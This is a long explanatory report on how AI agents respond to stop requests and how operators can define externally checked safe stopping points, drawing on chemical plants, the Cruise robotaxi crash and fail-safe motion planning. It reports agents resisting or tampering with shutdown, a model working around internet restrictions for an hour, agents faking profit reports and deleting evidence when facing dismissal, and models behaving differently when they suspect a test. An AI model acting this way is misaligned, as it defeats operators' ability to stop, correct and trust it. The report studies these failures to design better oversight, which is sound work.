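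Ambiguity therefore explains much of the resistance, but how clear an instruction has to be depends on the model and the wording. The Google DeepMind team found that Palisade's clarified prompts worked less well than its own. A commenter on the team's post argued that obeying a clear instruction does not show that a model never identified shutdown as an obstacle to its goals, since it may have done so but given the instruction more weight. The commenter also doubted that developers could write such an instruction for every kind of unwanted behaviour. According to another reply, a model may avoid shutdown because it blocks the task at hand, but explaining this does not require assuming a general drive to survive.

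Both explanations give the unfinished task a central role, so either should worry an operator who grants permission to delay. The permission may also bring back the uncertainty that Google DeepMind's instruction removed by ranking shutdown above everything else. An operator who lets an agent wait has to say instead that shutdown comes first unless stopping would do harm, and the agent has to decide whether that exception applies. Full compliance with an unconditional order is therefore weak evidence of how the same model would treat a conditional one.

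Thorstad also argues that the maths experiment is weak evidence of whether an agent would resist shutdown when continuing would be catastrophic, because the models' actions could do no significant harm. He adds that it is a single study of a single task, and that most of the non-compliance that remained after the clearer instructions came from Grok 4. Every ShutdownMod collection shows some non-compliance, though at widely varying rates, which partly answers the objection about a single task but not the one about harm. Perez also warns that such experiments show that a behaviour can happen, but not how often it will.

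### Would agents behave differently outside a test?

A model may behave better when it recognises a test than it would in real work. Biyani and colleagues asked two other language models to estimate the probability that each transcript came from an evaluation. The benchmark transcripts averaged more than 0.9 even before the stop request. The SWE-chat transcripts averaged 0.43 before the request, and including the request and response raised the average to 0.79. The two models tended to overestimate the probability, giving an average of 0.81 to a set of transcripts from real use. Their estimates are based on the transcripts and do not establish what the agents themselves noticed.

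Suspicion could also make an agent less compliant. The Google DeepMind team found that in 33% of the runs in which Gemini failed to comply, its output included speculation about whether the shutdown message was part of the puzzle. Failures after an advance warning were fewer, but 89% of them included such speculation. Agents might therefore resist real stop requests either more often or less often than test results suggest.

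Tests in which agents run real commands avoid some of this artificiality. *Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?* used a server health check, and OpenAI's older models GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini did not stop when told to in any of 40 trials. After the order, they ran about two and a half more commands on average, which was essentially the rest of the job. In half of the trials, the order appeared at the end of a command's output, and the agents never mentioned it. In the other half, it arrived as a message in the conversation, and they acknowledged it every time but kept working. In the same setting, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash stopped 80% of the time.

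If an agent keeps running after a stop request, the operator cannot tell from that alone whether it missed the request or ignored it. The difference matters when agents are allowed to delay shutdown, because an agent that missed the request has not judged whether stopping is safe. A firm could reduce the confusion by requiring the agent to acknowledge a stop request before it says whether it needs more time.

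Palisade Research's *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models, on robots!* extends the maths experiment to a physical machine. A language model controlled a robot dog and was tasked with patrolling a room with a large red shutdown button. When the model saw a person press the button, it interfered with the shutdown in 3 of 10 trials with the real robot and 52 of 100 in simulation. Ten trials are too few to show that the real robot was safer, because a true rate of 52% would still produce three or fewer cases in ten about 14% of the time. Explicit instructions to allow shutdown reduced the interference but did not eliminate it in simulation.

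Two related lines of research cover interruptions other than orders for the agent itself to shut down. *When Users Change Their Mind* (2026) tests six models on web tasks in which the user adds to, revises or retracts a request partway through. Fortune (2026) reports on University of California research into "peer preservation", in which models act to protect other models. If a main agent must pass a stop request to its sub-agents, how it responds to their shutdown could matter as much as how it responds to its own.

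### Persistence in real use

Records of real incidents rarely show how an agent responds to a stop request, perhaps because people often don't send one. Perez found no stop in about 80% of 1,213 incidents of harm involving AI.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a related problem with a model that the company built to work alone for very long periods and used internally under monitoring. Earlier models stopped and returned to the user when they ran into a technical restriction, but this one often kept trying. In one evaluation, its instructions were to post its results only to Slack, a workplace messaging service, but the task's own rules required it to submit them on GitHub, a public code-sharing site. The model spent an hour finding a way past the restrictions on its internet access, then submitted the results on GitHub.

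Nobody had told the model to stop, but it faced a conflict much like the one in the maths test, between a limit that the people in charge had set and something the task seemed to require, and it put the task first. OpenAI paused access to the model after this and similar incidents.

OpenAI also found that its models were worse at remembering instructions during long runs, and that training the new model to remember them kept it better behaved. An agent that forgets instructions could exceed its permission to delay even if its motives haven't changed. Suppose the payment firm tells its agent at 09:00 that it may finish the current batch after a stop request but must not start another. By 14:03 the agent might remember the permission but forget the limit. The firm could guard against this by repeating the whole rule in the stop request. ShutdownMod cannot measure such forgetting, because it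 puts the request and a reminder of how to verify it right in front of the agent.

### How the tests would score an honest delay

These experiments differ in what they count as a failure to stop, and in several of them an agent that delayed for a good reason would fail. Suppose the database agent answers the request at 14:03 by saying it needs to finish the current batch and then stops at 14:10. Biyani and colleagues would count the deferral as non-compliance. The agent would also fail in *Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?*, which counts an agent as having stopped only if it issues no further commands. Palisade measures successful interference with the shutdown mechanism, so it would not count a request for more time as a failure.

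*Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (2026) contains a grading guide that defines resistance differently. It counts an agent as resisting if it asks to postpone the shutdown, but not if it offers to finish tasks, export data or write notes for a handover. An agent that just carries on with its task is not counted as resisting either. The database agent might therefore get a better grade for finishing the batch in silence than for explaining itself and asking for more time, even though an operator would want it to explain and ask.

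A low score on Google DeepMind's strict compliance measure can also combine behaviour that permission to delay would allow with behaviour that no operator would accept. Gemini's non-compliant actions included trying to submit its answers early and to save its results before the shutdown. Some of these attempts look like an effort to leave the work in good order, but others involved tampering with the shutdown mechanism.

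The written standard behind *Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?* comes closest to letting an agent delay shutdown until it is safe to stop. Under the standard, agents should stop gracefully, complete "only the minimal step needed to leave a safe state", and not treat an incomplete task as a reason to continue. But agents in the trials received a notice to stop immediately and issue no further commands, so the trials did not test the exception for reaching a safe state.

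None of the other experiments gave an agent permission to delay and then followed it until it stopped, either. A search of recent preprints found no such test, though it could easily have missed one. On the two benchmarks, Biyani and colleagues ended each interaction when the agent deferred, so an agent that would have delayed for one minute received the same score as one that would have delayed forever.

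A suitable experiment would separately vary whether the agent has work left and whether stopping would do harm. The existing tests cover only two of the four combinations.

| | Stopping does no harm | Stopping does harm until a known time |
|---|---|---|
| Work left to do | Most existing tests | No test found |
| No work left | Google DeepMind's late shutdown order | No test found |

Every agent in the experiment would have the same permission to continue until stopping was safe. An agent that used the permission honestly would stop at once if stopping did no harm, and otherwise wait until the time when stopping was known to be safe, whether or not it had work left. If an agent used the permission to finish its task, it would delay more often, or for longer, when work remained. The experimenters could measure the minutes between the first safe point and the actual stop. Nobody seems to have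 measured this delay, which is the k in the earlier calculation, where an operator does better to let the agent judge as long as k is under 7.5 minutes.

The experimenters could catch an agent prolonging a period when stopping is unsafe only if they also let its commands take effect. ShutdownMod blocks those commands, so an agent in those tests could not make stopping unsafe, although it could say that it was.

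## Safe points defined and measured outside the agent

A firm that lets an agent delay shutdown does not know how far to trust the agent's judgement. It can rely on that judgement much less by using an external criterion, a test for a safe point that someone other than the agent defines and measures. The agent may still keep working after a stop request, but it no longer decides when to stop.

Before the database move starts, the payment firm would write down the states in which its agent may stop. Two states would cover most requests.

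| Permitted stopping state | What a separate program checks | Earliest time after a request at 14:03 |
|---|---|---|
| Batch finished | Every account and payment in the batch is on the new server, and the firm's software uses the new copies | 14:10 |
| Batch undone | Nothing from the batch is on the new server, and the software uses the old records | 14:04 |

The firm writes the list before anyone knows when a shutdown request will come, so the agent can't redefine "finished" afterwards. The list also shows the operator that undoing the batch takes one minute and finishing it takes seven, even if the agent leaves this out.

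The firm can run a program with its own password that reads both servers from a machine the agent cannot reach. After a stop request, the program repeats its checks every few seconds and cuts the agent off as soon as one of them passes. The agent that relied on a stale status page would stop at 14:10 instead of 14:15, because its error about the records would no longer affect the timing.

The firm could instead give the agent the list and trust it to stop when a test passes, but people do badly under a similar arrangement. Pilots must abandon a landing if the approach becomes unstable, yet Perez cites a Flight Safety Foundation finding that they do so only about 3% of the time.

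Even a perfect checker would not stop the agent from delaying shutdown by starting its next batch at 14:09, because the records really would disagree at 14:10. The firm therefore also has to limit the agent's control over the situation that the program measures. It could make the new server refuse new batches once a stop request has arrived. The agent could still copy the current batch slowly. Having a simple script take over the copying at 14:03 would prevent this, but the firm would have to write and test a script that can pick up a batch halfway. That is feasible for a database move but much less so for a negotiation with a supplier.

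### Safety systems in chemical plants

Chemical plants have to shut down in a set order to avoid causing a release, and they have used external criteria for this for decades. A safety instrumented system carries out the sequence automatically. HSE's *Functional safety*, a guide from Britain's workplace safety regulator, describes sensors and logic that detect a dangerous condition, and "final elements" such as valves that bring the plant to a safe state. For example, if a reactor must never exceed 180°C and the system's own thermometer reads 181°C, the system shuts off the feed and opens the cooling water. Engineers choose the limit and the sequence in advance. Commonly, a loss of power or signal also drives the plant towards its safe state, so this kind of failure causes an unnecessary shutdown instead of a missed one.

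A separate control system runs the plant from day to day, for example by keeping the reactor at 150°C. If the two systems shared one thermometer to save money and it stuck at 140°C, the control system would keep adding heat and the safety system would not detect the overheating. The 61508 Association's *Integrated and Separate* (2017), a guide for companies that buy and run such equipment, calls separation a "fundamental requirement". HSE guidance for inspectors includes independence between control and safety functions even for low-integrity safety functions, which the plant relies on for only a modest reduction in risk. Instrumentation Tools' *SIS interlock system*, a post on an engineers' forum, lists sensors, wiring, logic and actuators among the parts to keep separate.

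A small amount of sharing can undo most of the benefit. Suppose the control system fails dangerously once every 10 years on average, and the safety system fails to respond one time in 100. If the failures are independent, an accident happens about once in 1,000 years. If one control failure in ten comes from a part that both systems share, and so disables both, the yearly chance of an accident is

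0.1 × (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.01) ≈ 0.011,

or about one accident every 92 years.

The payment firm would make the same mistake if its checker read the agent's progress log instead of inspecting the servers. A language model of the same kind as the agent might also be a poor checker, because it could apply the same wrong definition of "consistent".

Keeping the safety system separate is harder when it runs on software. In 2017, investigators found malware, later named Triton, in a Saudi petrochemical plant. According to Perez, its makers built it to reprogram the plant's safety controllers, and it was discovered only because it accidentally shut the plant down. An agent that could edit the software that checks it could change the result without falsifying any records.

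The comparison with a plant also has a limit. Engineers can design a reactor to reach a stable condition when the power fails. A half-copied batch has no such condition, so the firm has to keep something running to finish or undo it.

### Stopping a car in traffic

A self-driving car is more like the database agent, since the right place to stop depends on where the car is. If it stops in a traffic lane, another car may hit it from behind, but to reach the kerb it has to keep driving with whatever fault made it need to stop. Engineers call the stopped state it aims for a minimal risk condition. Koopman (2024) points out in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* that the name is misleading, because the term refers only to a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash, even if the remaining risk is not the lowest available.

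Regulators have taken part of the decision about when to stop away from the car. UN Regulation No. 157, in force since January 2021 according to United Nations treaty records, covers systems that keep a car in its lane without the driver's help. According to the copy of the text published by MarkLines, a car industry information service, the system issues a "transition demand" for the driver to take over and at that moment suspends any on-board display the driver is using for something else. The driver can override the system at any time. If the driver does not respond properly, the car must be able to come to a stop, so the lack of a response does not permit it to keep driving. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* lists amendments from January 2023 that raised the maximum speed to 130 km/h and added provisions on lane changes and minimal risk manoeuvres.

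Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary that ran driverless taxis in San Francisco, had also defined its cars' stopping responses in advance. With some faults, a car would pull over. If it lost its main driving system, it would stop quickly in its lane. After a collision, its response depended on its estimate of how serious the impact was.

On 2 October 2023, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which also hit and ran over her. Cruise (2024) released an investigation it had commissioned from the law firm Quinn Emanuel, with a technical analysis by the engineering consultancy Exponent. The car stopped about 1.8 seconds after it hit her and stayed still for less than a tenth of a second. It then set off to pull over, dragging her underneath for about 20 feet (6 metres) at up to 7.7 mph.

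Exponent found no hardware failure or software fault behind this. The car's response depended on where the impact had been, which it inferred from its tracking of nearby objects just before the collision. At that point the pedestrian was largely hidden from its laser sensors, and only a raised leg, bent towards the next lane, was in view. The car therefore recorded a side collision, for which its rules prescribed a move to the outermost lane, whereas a frontal collision would have triggered an emergency stop. The car was already in the outermost lane, but its map had the edge of that lane wrong, so it did not accept its position as a place to stop.

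The car misjudged where to stop, and nothing in the investigation suggests that it was exploiting its freedom to choose. It had no passengers, and pulling over would not have advanced any task. An agent can therefore leave a safe point for a worse one even when it has nothing to gain by continuing.

Cruise's engineers had defined the car's responses beforehand, including the right one, but the car misjudged the situation using the same sensors and tracking that it used for driving. The dragging ended when sensors showed that one rear wheel was turning out of step with the others, and the car treated this as a malfunction and stopped. Quinn Emanuel's report estimated that the car might otherwise have continued for up to 100 feet. The wheel sensors could not recognise a person, but they did not depend on the object tracking that had failed.

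Staff at Cruise's remote assistance centre connected to the car within five seconds of the impact, and one later recalled that "you could see and hear the bumps". By then the car was already pulling over. Koopman argues that it should have waited for them, and that no car should move after a collision until it is clear where every pedestrian is, including anyone underneath. Waiting blocks a lane, and Koopman suggests that public criticism of stranded robotaxis may have pushed the designers towards moving quickly, but here a few seconds would have been enough for a person to see what had happened.

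Cruise later recalled the software on 950 vehicles. The *ODI Resume* (2025) from NHTSA, the US vehicle safety regulator, records that Cruise told the agency a car with the new version would have remained stationary. Koopman warns that the published investigation is heavily redacted in places and advises readers to assume that it shows Cruise in the best possible light. Even so, its main technical finding is unfavourable to Cruise, because Exponent concluded that an alert human driver would have noticed an impact and would not have driven on without investigating.

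### A halt "in a safe state"

Article 14(4)(e) of the EU AI Act requires that the people overseeing a high-risk system be able to bring it to a halt "in a safe state". The system's provider must build in this ability, assess the necessary oversight measures in its technical documentation, and describe those measures in the instructions for use.

These provisions do not define the safe state. Perez points out that they also do not specify who may order a halt, on what evidence or with what expertise. Nor do they settle the consequences if the halt fails, comes too late or was unjustified. The provider will probably have to define the safe state for its own product, so the definition would come from outside the agent but from a company that profits while the agent runs. Under the Act's preamble, a system should also have built-in constraints "that cannot be overridden by the system itself".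 This wording fits a separate checker better than an agent that judges its own safe points.

Perez's October 2026 survey of forty AI governance instruments, including technical standards, identifies none that fills the gap. Only seven contain a binding requirement to stop anything, and only three of those cover a system already running. None gives a complete account of what to preserve during a stop or when work may resume. The international standard ISO/IEC 42001 offers guidance on rollback plans and the ability to turn features off, which could help an operator reach an earlier state but not determine whether that state is safe. The survey is probably not exhaustive, and it leaves out laws on activities that existed before AI, such as vehicle codes.

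Machinery standards distinguish a category 0 stop, which removes power immediately, from a category 1 stop, which brings the machine to a controlled halt and then removes power. The payment firm could model its rule on the category 1 stop, so that the agent finishes or undoes the batch and then loses its access to the servers. The firm would still have to define what counts as a finished batch.

### When the agent can change what the checker reads

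The database agent needs permission to write to both servers, so it could delete one payment at 14:09 to make the checker's test fail. The checker would then read the servers correctly and report that the batch was incomplete. Perez describes a case study in which AI agents managing finances, when facing dismissal, faked their profit reports and overwrote the raw data to destroy the evidence. The scenario was designed to put the agents under pressure, so it shows that such tampering is possible but not how common it is.

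The firm can respond by comparing the servers with a record that the agent can't alter, such as the bank's own list of payments or a log where the servers record every change. The log would show that the agent deleted the payment at 14:09. This requires extra storage and stricter control of passwords, and it may add delay. If the bank updates its list only once an hour, a check against it at 14:10 might have to wait until 15:00.

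An agent might also study the checker to learn how to satisfy or defeat it. An independent investigation of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, which Perez cites, found that OpenAI's agents seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the program that scored them worked. The payment firm could keep its tests secret, but an honest agent needs to know what state to aim for. A reasonable compromise is to tell the agent which stopping states the firm permits but hide how the checker samples the records.

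### Situations off the list and tests that never pass

A list written in advance will miss some situations. Suppose the new server loses its connection at 14:06. The agent can't finish the batch, and the program can't confirm that the agent has undone it, so neither row of the table applies.

The usual reply is to define a fallback for anything the list does not cover, such as freezing payments on the affected accounts and calling an engineer. If the 20 batches are the same size, this blocks one customer in 20 until the engineer resolves the problem. That may be acceptable on a quiet afternoon but very bad on payday, so the firm has to choose a fallback that suits the task.

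The firm could also let the agent propose stopping states for its own plan, which the firm would approve before work begins. This suits an agent whose plans nobody can foresee. But an agent that aims to finish its task has a reason to propose states that come late, so the firm should check how soon the agent can reach each one from any point in the plan. Someone also has to approve the states for every new plan, which could take up much of the time the agent was meant to save.

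Longer lists do not help if the agent or checker matches the situation to the wrong entry, as the Cruise car did. The car needed either a better measurement or a cautious rule for cases of doubt, such as staying still after any collision until a person has checked the situation.

The opposite problem is a test so strict that it never passes. Suppose customers make five payments a second during the move, and each takes two seconds to appear on the new server. At any moment an average of ten payments have reached the old server but not the new one. If payments arrive at random, the chance that none is in transit is

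e^(−10) ≈ 0.005%.

A program that required a perfect match and checked once a minute would take about 22,000 checks, or 15 days, on average to find one, even though nothing was wrong with the records.

The firm can avoid this by ignoring any mismatch less than ten seconds old. The test then passes as soon as the batch is complete, but it doesn't cover the last ten seconds of payments, about 50 of them, so somebody has to check those after the agent has stopped. A looser tolerance, such as allowing 100 missing payments of any age, would be simpler but could hide a real loss. If no reasonable tolerance makes the test pass, the firm needs a deadline.

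A test can also fail because the checker's information is wrong. The Cruise car's first stopping place was in the outermost lane, as required, but the car rejected it because of the faulty map. Before relying on a test, the firm should check that it passes on records the firm knows to be consistent.

### When the agent knows more than the checker

At 14:10 the program finds the batch complete and is about to cut the agent off. The agent has just sent the bank a file of refunds and must answer a confirmation request at 14:12, or the bank will cancel the refunds. The program only counts records on two servers, so it has no information about the file. In this case the agent's judgement of whether it is safe to stop is better than the external criterion, and ignoring it would do harm.

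The firm can use the agent's report as evidence without letting the agent make the decision. California separated these roles in a similar way for oil refineries after a fire at Chevron's Richmond plant in 2012. As Perez explains, any employee may recommend a shutdown over a safety hazard, but the qualified operator in charge of the unit has the authority to order one. The database agent could likewise recommend a delay but not impose one.

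How much weight the recommendation deserves depends on how often the agent makes it when stopping is in fact safe. In terms of odds,

odds of harm after an objection = odds before × P(objects | unsafe) / P(objects | safe).

Suppose that when the program's test passes, stopping is still unsafe 5% of the time for reasons the program can't detect. With the costs from the earlier example, the firm should stop the agent once the risk falls below 10%.

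| Agent | Objects when stopping is unsafe | Objects when stopping is safe | Risk after an objection | What the firm should do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reliable | 98% | 2% | 72% | Wait |
| Biased towards its task | 98% | 50% | 9% | Stop it |
| Always objects | 100% | 100% | 5% | Stop it |

An agent that objects too often therefore loses its influence, which gives it some reason to be accurate. But about one in eleven of the biased agent's overridden objections is correct, and in those cases the firm does the harm the agent warned of.

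The firm can estimate these rates from drills in which it already knows whether stopping is safe. The estimates will be misleading if the agent recognises the drills, or if it objects honestly in all of them but falsely objects to a real stop that it particularly wants to avoid.

A specific objection is more useful because somebody can check it. If the agent says a bank is waiting for a reply about a file of refunds, the operator can ask the bank, whereas "stopping is unsafe" gives her nothing to investigate. Checking requires the operator to be available and have access to the right information. At Cruise, some of the remote assistance staff saw almost immediately that the car was moving, but the company's incident team initially classed the crash as a minor collision. The first company-wide message about the dragging went out at 3:45 the next morning, more than six hours after the crash.

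Checking also takes time, and an agent could delay shutdown further by raising a new objection each time the operator resolves the last one. The firm can require the agent, when it acknowledges the stop request, to list everything it knows of that would make stopping unsafe. If a payment bounces after that, at 14:08, the agent can still report it, but the operator should ask the bank when it bounced before she allows more time.

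## Plans that can be stopped safely at any time

The payment firm has to weigh the agent's objections to shutdown only because the agent's plan includes periods when stopping is unsafe. The firm could instead accept only plans that always leave a safe way to stop. The agent would then need no permission to delay, and if it reported that stopping was unsafe, the operator would know that something had gone wrong.

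Yudkowsky (2016), in *Abortable plans*, describes an early version of this idea. An AI told to paint a car pink starts by building tiny self-copying machines to do the painting. If someone presses its shutdown button, the AI switches off, but the machines it has already made may carry on. An AI with an abort button would have designed the machines so that one instruction, given at any time, makes them and all their copies destroy themselves. Yudkowsky calls a plan abortable if people can readily switch it to having very little net effect on the world.

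Software agents also schedule jobs that still run after the agent is stopped. Suppose that at 13:30 the database agent scheduled 200 price changes to run overnight. Cutting the agent off at 14:03 does not cancel them. If the agent had given all 200 jobs the same label, a single command could remove them. Alternatively, the scheduler could drop any job that nobody renews within the hour. This would work even if a thief controlled the agent, but it suits only jobs that are harmless to drop.

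An abort goes further than a safe stop because it also undoes the work already done. Suppose the move began at 13:00, and at 14:00 six groups of accounts are on the new server and 14 are still on the old one. The agent can stop safely here because the records are consistent, but an abort would also have to move the six groups back, along with every payment made since. An operator who wants to do some maintenance needs only the safe stop, but she needs the abort if the agent has been copying the wrong records.

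### Checking the way out before each move

Engineers have worked out how to keep a safe stop available for self-driving cars. Magdici and Althoff, in *Fail-Safe Motion Planning of Autonomous Vehicles*, describe a planner that always maintains an emergency manoeuvre to bring the car to a stop without hitting anything. Pek and Althoff (2021), in *Fail-Safe Motion Planning for Online Verification of Autonomous Vehicles Using Convex Optimization*, present a later version that checks each planned movement while the car is driving. It repeats these steps many times:

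1. A planner proposes a comfortable route, based on what other road users will most likely do.
2. The system calculates every place that those road users could legally reach.
3. It finds the last point on the route from which the car could still avoid all of those places.
4. From that point, it plans a fail-safe trajectory, such as braking to a standstill, that ends in a safe state.
5. If this succeeds, the car may drive the first part of the route with the fail-safe trajectory attached as its ending. If it fails, the car continues with the last verified plan, including that plan's ending.

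A safe state has to be more than one in which the car is not touching anything. A car doing 100 km/h ten metres from a wall has not hit it yet, but no steering or braking will save it. Pek and Althoff therefore define safety by recursion, so that a state is safe if a collision-free path leads from it to another safe state. One way to meet this condition is to keep far enough behind the car in front to stop even if it brakes as hard as it can. If the front car can brake at least as hard as the one behind, the distance needed is

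v² / 2a − w² / 2b + vδ,

where v and a are the rear car's speed and maximum braking, w and b are the front car's, and δ is the rear car's reaction time. With both cars at 20 metres per second, equal brakes and a reaction time of half a second, the gap must be at least 10 metres. If the car in front is stationary and the rear car can brake at 8 metres per second squared, it must be at least 35.

Induction shows that the car always has a safe way to stop. The car begins at a standstill and stays there until the system verifies a first plan. Now suppose the car is following a verified plan in one planning cycle. If the system verifies a new plan in the next cycle, the car follows it. If not, the car completes the old plan, which ends in a safe state. A car that is safe in one cycle is therefore safe in the next, and since it starts safe, it is safe in every cycle.

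In the procrastination paradox, each version of an agent also relies on the next one to press the button, so none ever does. The car avoids this because it already has a way to stop and never counts on finding one later.

The method also reverses the effect of a failed check. The car stops when the system cannot establish that continuing is safe, whereas an agent with permission to delay shutdown keeps going when it cannot establish that stopping is safe. In the car, a check that wrongly rejects a safe plan causes an unnecessary stop, which is annoying but limits the damage, while a check that wrongly passes a dangerous plan is still dangerous.

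Pek and Althoff designed their check to work with any planner, so nobody has to trust the planner that proposes the route. They tested it on a BMW 7 Series, including with random steering and acceleration commands. They also measured how often it intervened in recorded city traffic, and concluded that it could greatly reduce accidents without making the car overly cautious. They ruled out machine learning for the fail-safe trajectories because that part has to be auditable and produce an answer in time. A firm could do the same by having a language model propose each step and a much simpler program verify that there is still a safe way to stop.

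A system that can safely stop at any time may still need time to do so. In *Tackling Occlusions & Limited Sensor Range with Set-based Safety Verification* (2018), which uses a similar induction, the time needed to reach a safe state determines how far ahead the system has to look. At the paper's chosen braking rate of 4 metres per second squared, a car travelling at 50 km/h needs about 3.5 seconds and 24 metres to stop. Braking twice as hard would halve both. Gentler braking is more comfortable, but the system has to rule out more of what could happen while the car is stopping, and the car is more likely to need its emergency manoeuvre.

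For those 3.5 seconds the car is still moving, but it is carrying out a manoeuvre that has already passed the check, so it has no decision left to make about when to stop. Pek and Althoff start the emergency manoeuvre as late as possible, because designers usually want safety systems to interfere as little as they can. An operator's stop request would instead need a manoeuvre that starts as early as possible.

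### What the proof assumes about other traffic

The induction depends on the prediction in step 2. Pek and Althoff assume that other road users obey traffic law, though their prediction method can adjust to individual misbehaviour. They also assume that vehicles behind the car keep a safe distance, so the system ignores the traffic behind it when the car stays in its lane. If another driver runs into the car anyway, its makers can show that the other driver broke the rules, but the passengers may still be hurt. The proof therefore supports the claim that the car will not cause a collision, but not the stronger claim that it will not be in one.

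Another assumption is that the car detects every obstacle as soon as it comes into view. The Cruise car could see only a raised leg and misjudged the collision that followed. Errors in the model of the car itself are easier to handle, because the system can treat every obstacle as slightly larger than it is.

Without the assumption about traffic law, hardly any route would pass the check, because any car might swerve across the road at any moment. Even with the assumption, the area that other vehicles might occupy grows quickly as the system looks further ahead. Pek and Althoff therefore verify only the first part of a route and its ending.

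An agent working in a company's software can't rely on others to follow set rules, as drivers follow a highway code. A colleague may edit a record in the middle of a batch, or a bank may change how it handles refunds. The company can enforce some rules through access rights, such as by locking a group of accounts so that nobody else can change their details during the copying. It can't restrict the bank in this way, so the check has to allow for the bank doing something unexpected.

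### A database move that can stop at 14:03

Databases already handle this with transactions, which are groups of changes that either all take effect or all fail. If the power goes off halfway through a transaction, the database rolls back, undoing the changes made so far. The firm would do better to complete each batch in its own small transaction than to make the whole move one transaction, because undoing the whole move might take hours, and customers' payments could be held up until that finished.

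In the original plan, the records disagree during a batch because the firm's software depends on both servers while the agent is still copying. The new plan avoids this. A table on the old server lists which server holds each group of accounts, and the firm's software checks this table before every payment. From 14:00 the agent copies a group to the new server, but the software keeps using the old records. In the last five seconds before 14:10, the old server holds back new payments for that group. During this pause, the agent copies over any payments that arrived during the batch, and a separate program compares the two servers. A single transaction then switches the group's entry in the table to the new server.

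| When the agent is cut off | Records the software uses | Cleanup | Work lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14:03, while copying | Old | New server deletes the partial copy | 3 minutes |
| Just before 14:10, while payments are on hold | Old | New server deletes the copy, old server releases the payments | 10 minutes |
| Just after 14:10 | New | None | None |

The agent can't release the held payments once it has been cut off, so the old server should release them automatically after ten seconds and reject any later attempt to switch that group.

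A stop request at 14:03 now loses three minutes of copying, and a stop at any time loses at most one batch. The six finished batches stay in place. The operator can stop the agent without asking it anything. If she is in no hurry, she can still let it finish at 14:10 and keep those three minutes of work, but she is now choosing to wait for convenience.

Since stopping no longer harms the records, the firm can choose the length of a batch by cost alone. Suppose that each batch involves b minutes of copying and c minutes of checking and switching, and that stops come every M minutes on average. A stop wastes half a batch on average, so the time lost per minute of copying is roughly

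c / b + b / 2M,

which is smallest when b = √(2cM). With one minute of checking and switching, the best batch has about 11 minutes of copying if stops come hourly and about 54 if they come once a day. Under permission to delay, 54-minute batches would have meant a much longer wait for a safe point.

Rolling back a transaction does not recall an email or return money that has left the bank. An agent can reduce this problem by doing the reversible steps first and leaving the irreversible ones until everything else has passed its checks. Some actions can be offset later, but not always completely. For example, a refund returns a mistaken charge but does not cover any overdraft fee the charge caused. If each payment carries a unique number, the bank can ignore a duplicate sent by a restarted agent.

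Checkpoints save the agent's progress, such as a list of the six finished batches, so a restarted agent can begin with the seventh. They do not keep the records consistent on their own. In the original plan, a checkpoint at 14:03 would have let the agent resume later, but customers would have faced mismatched records until it did.

The agent can also keep a written procedure that lets someone else finish or undo the batch, listing the accounts involved, the commands to run, the access required and the people to call. San Francisco had no such procedure for the network that only Terry Childs could restore. The firm should have an engineer who has never worked on the move follow the procedure, because the agent may have left out a step by mistake or to make itself harder to replace.

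The best way to test whether a plan can be stopped safely is to stop it while it is running, preferably on a copy of the database. If the plan were unsafe only during the five-second hold, 100 stops at random times would have a 43% chance of missing it, so the testers should time some of the stops to fall during the hold.

### OpenAI's advice on irreversible actions

The October 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec asked its models to make similar preparations. Before taking irreversible actions, a model should try to reduce the problems caused if its plan fails or the system is "abruptly shut down", whether by a crash or a stop-work request. OpenAI suggested backing up the current state, doing a successful dry run, recording what the model has done and how to reverse it, and keeping the work easy for authorised people to follow and interrupt.

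The document also told models to prefer approaches they can reverse, especially without extra work from the user. In one example, a user asks a model to delete old promotional emails and the model offers to archive them instead.

This advice gives a model a reason to prepare for a stop, which the utility-indifferent agents studied by Soares and colleagues lacked. It also has the model prepare before the risky step, when there may be no stop request to resist. But it is much weaker than the rule for cars, because a model that finds no good way to limit the damage may still go ahead. The model itself also decides whether its precautions are enough, and a precaution such as a backup does nothing until someone restores it.

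In 2025, OpenAI treated this principle as a root-level rule, which developers and users could not override. Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores como un humano* (2026) reports that the October 2026 version makes the control of side effects a user-level principle, with clearer guidance on authorisation and trade-offs. Under the 2025 definitions, developers and users could explicitly override user-level principles. If that still holds, a firm in a hurry could tell its agent to skip the backups. A firm that wants every plan to be stoppable should therefore enforce this itself.

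### Work that cannot stop halfway

Some tasks include a period when stopping is unsafe, however well they are planned. A surgeon who has cut through a blood vessel has to close it before leaving the patient. An aircraft cannot stop in the air. Its pilot can break off a landing and try again, but must still land before the fuel runs out.

Even then, it may be possible to stop the agent without stopping the task, if a standby is ready to continue it. For example, a second surgeon can finish an operation, and a co-pilot can land a plane. The standby has to be close enough to take over in time and has to know what has already happened. For a software agent, the standby could be an engineer with the written procedure, or a simple script if the remaining steps are predictable.

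In other cases a stoppable plan exists but is too slow. Suppose a failed server costs the firm 50 a minute, and a stoppable repair takes 20 minutes longer than a quick one, which adds 1,000 to the cost. The quick repair is unsafe to interrupt, and doing so would cost 5,000. If there is a 2% chance that the operator will need to stop the agent during the quick repair, the expected cost of an interruption is 100. The quick repair is then the better choice, unless interrupting it could cause harm far worse than a financial loss.

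When the firm accepts an unsafe interval, the operator should approve it before it begins. Suppose that a bank takes several minutes to receive a file of refunds, and that interrupting the transfer could leave some customers paid twice. Before sending the file, the agent would tell the operator why it has found no alternative that can be stopped safely, how long the transfer should take at most, what an interruption would damage and who could take over. If she refuses, or a stop request arrives first, the agent does not start. Refusing at this point does little harm. If she first heard about the transfer halfway through, she would have to choose between the harm of interrupting it and the harm of letting it continue.

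The operator should base the maximum length on records of past transfers, not on the agent's own estimate. If only one of the last 1,000 files took longer than eight minutes, an eight-minute limit would interrupt about one legitimate transfer in 1,000. A one-hour limit would interrupt almost none, but it would let the agent prolong a typical transfer by more than 50 minutes without breaking the rule. The limit restrains the agent only if something outside the agent enforces it.

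An operator who approves each unsafe interval separately can miss how much of the day the intervals take up together. Fifty transfers of eight minutes each take 400 minutes, or 28% of the day, if they do not overlap. More than a quarter of stop requests sent at random times would then arrive when stopping was unsafe. The firm can also set a daily limit on the total unsafe time. Fewer approvals would make each one more meaningful, since OpenAI warns that people who have to confirm too many small actions may get into the habit of confirming everything.

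## Time limits on delay

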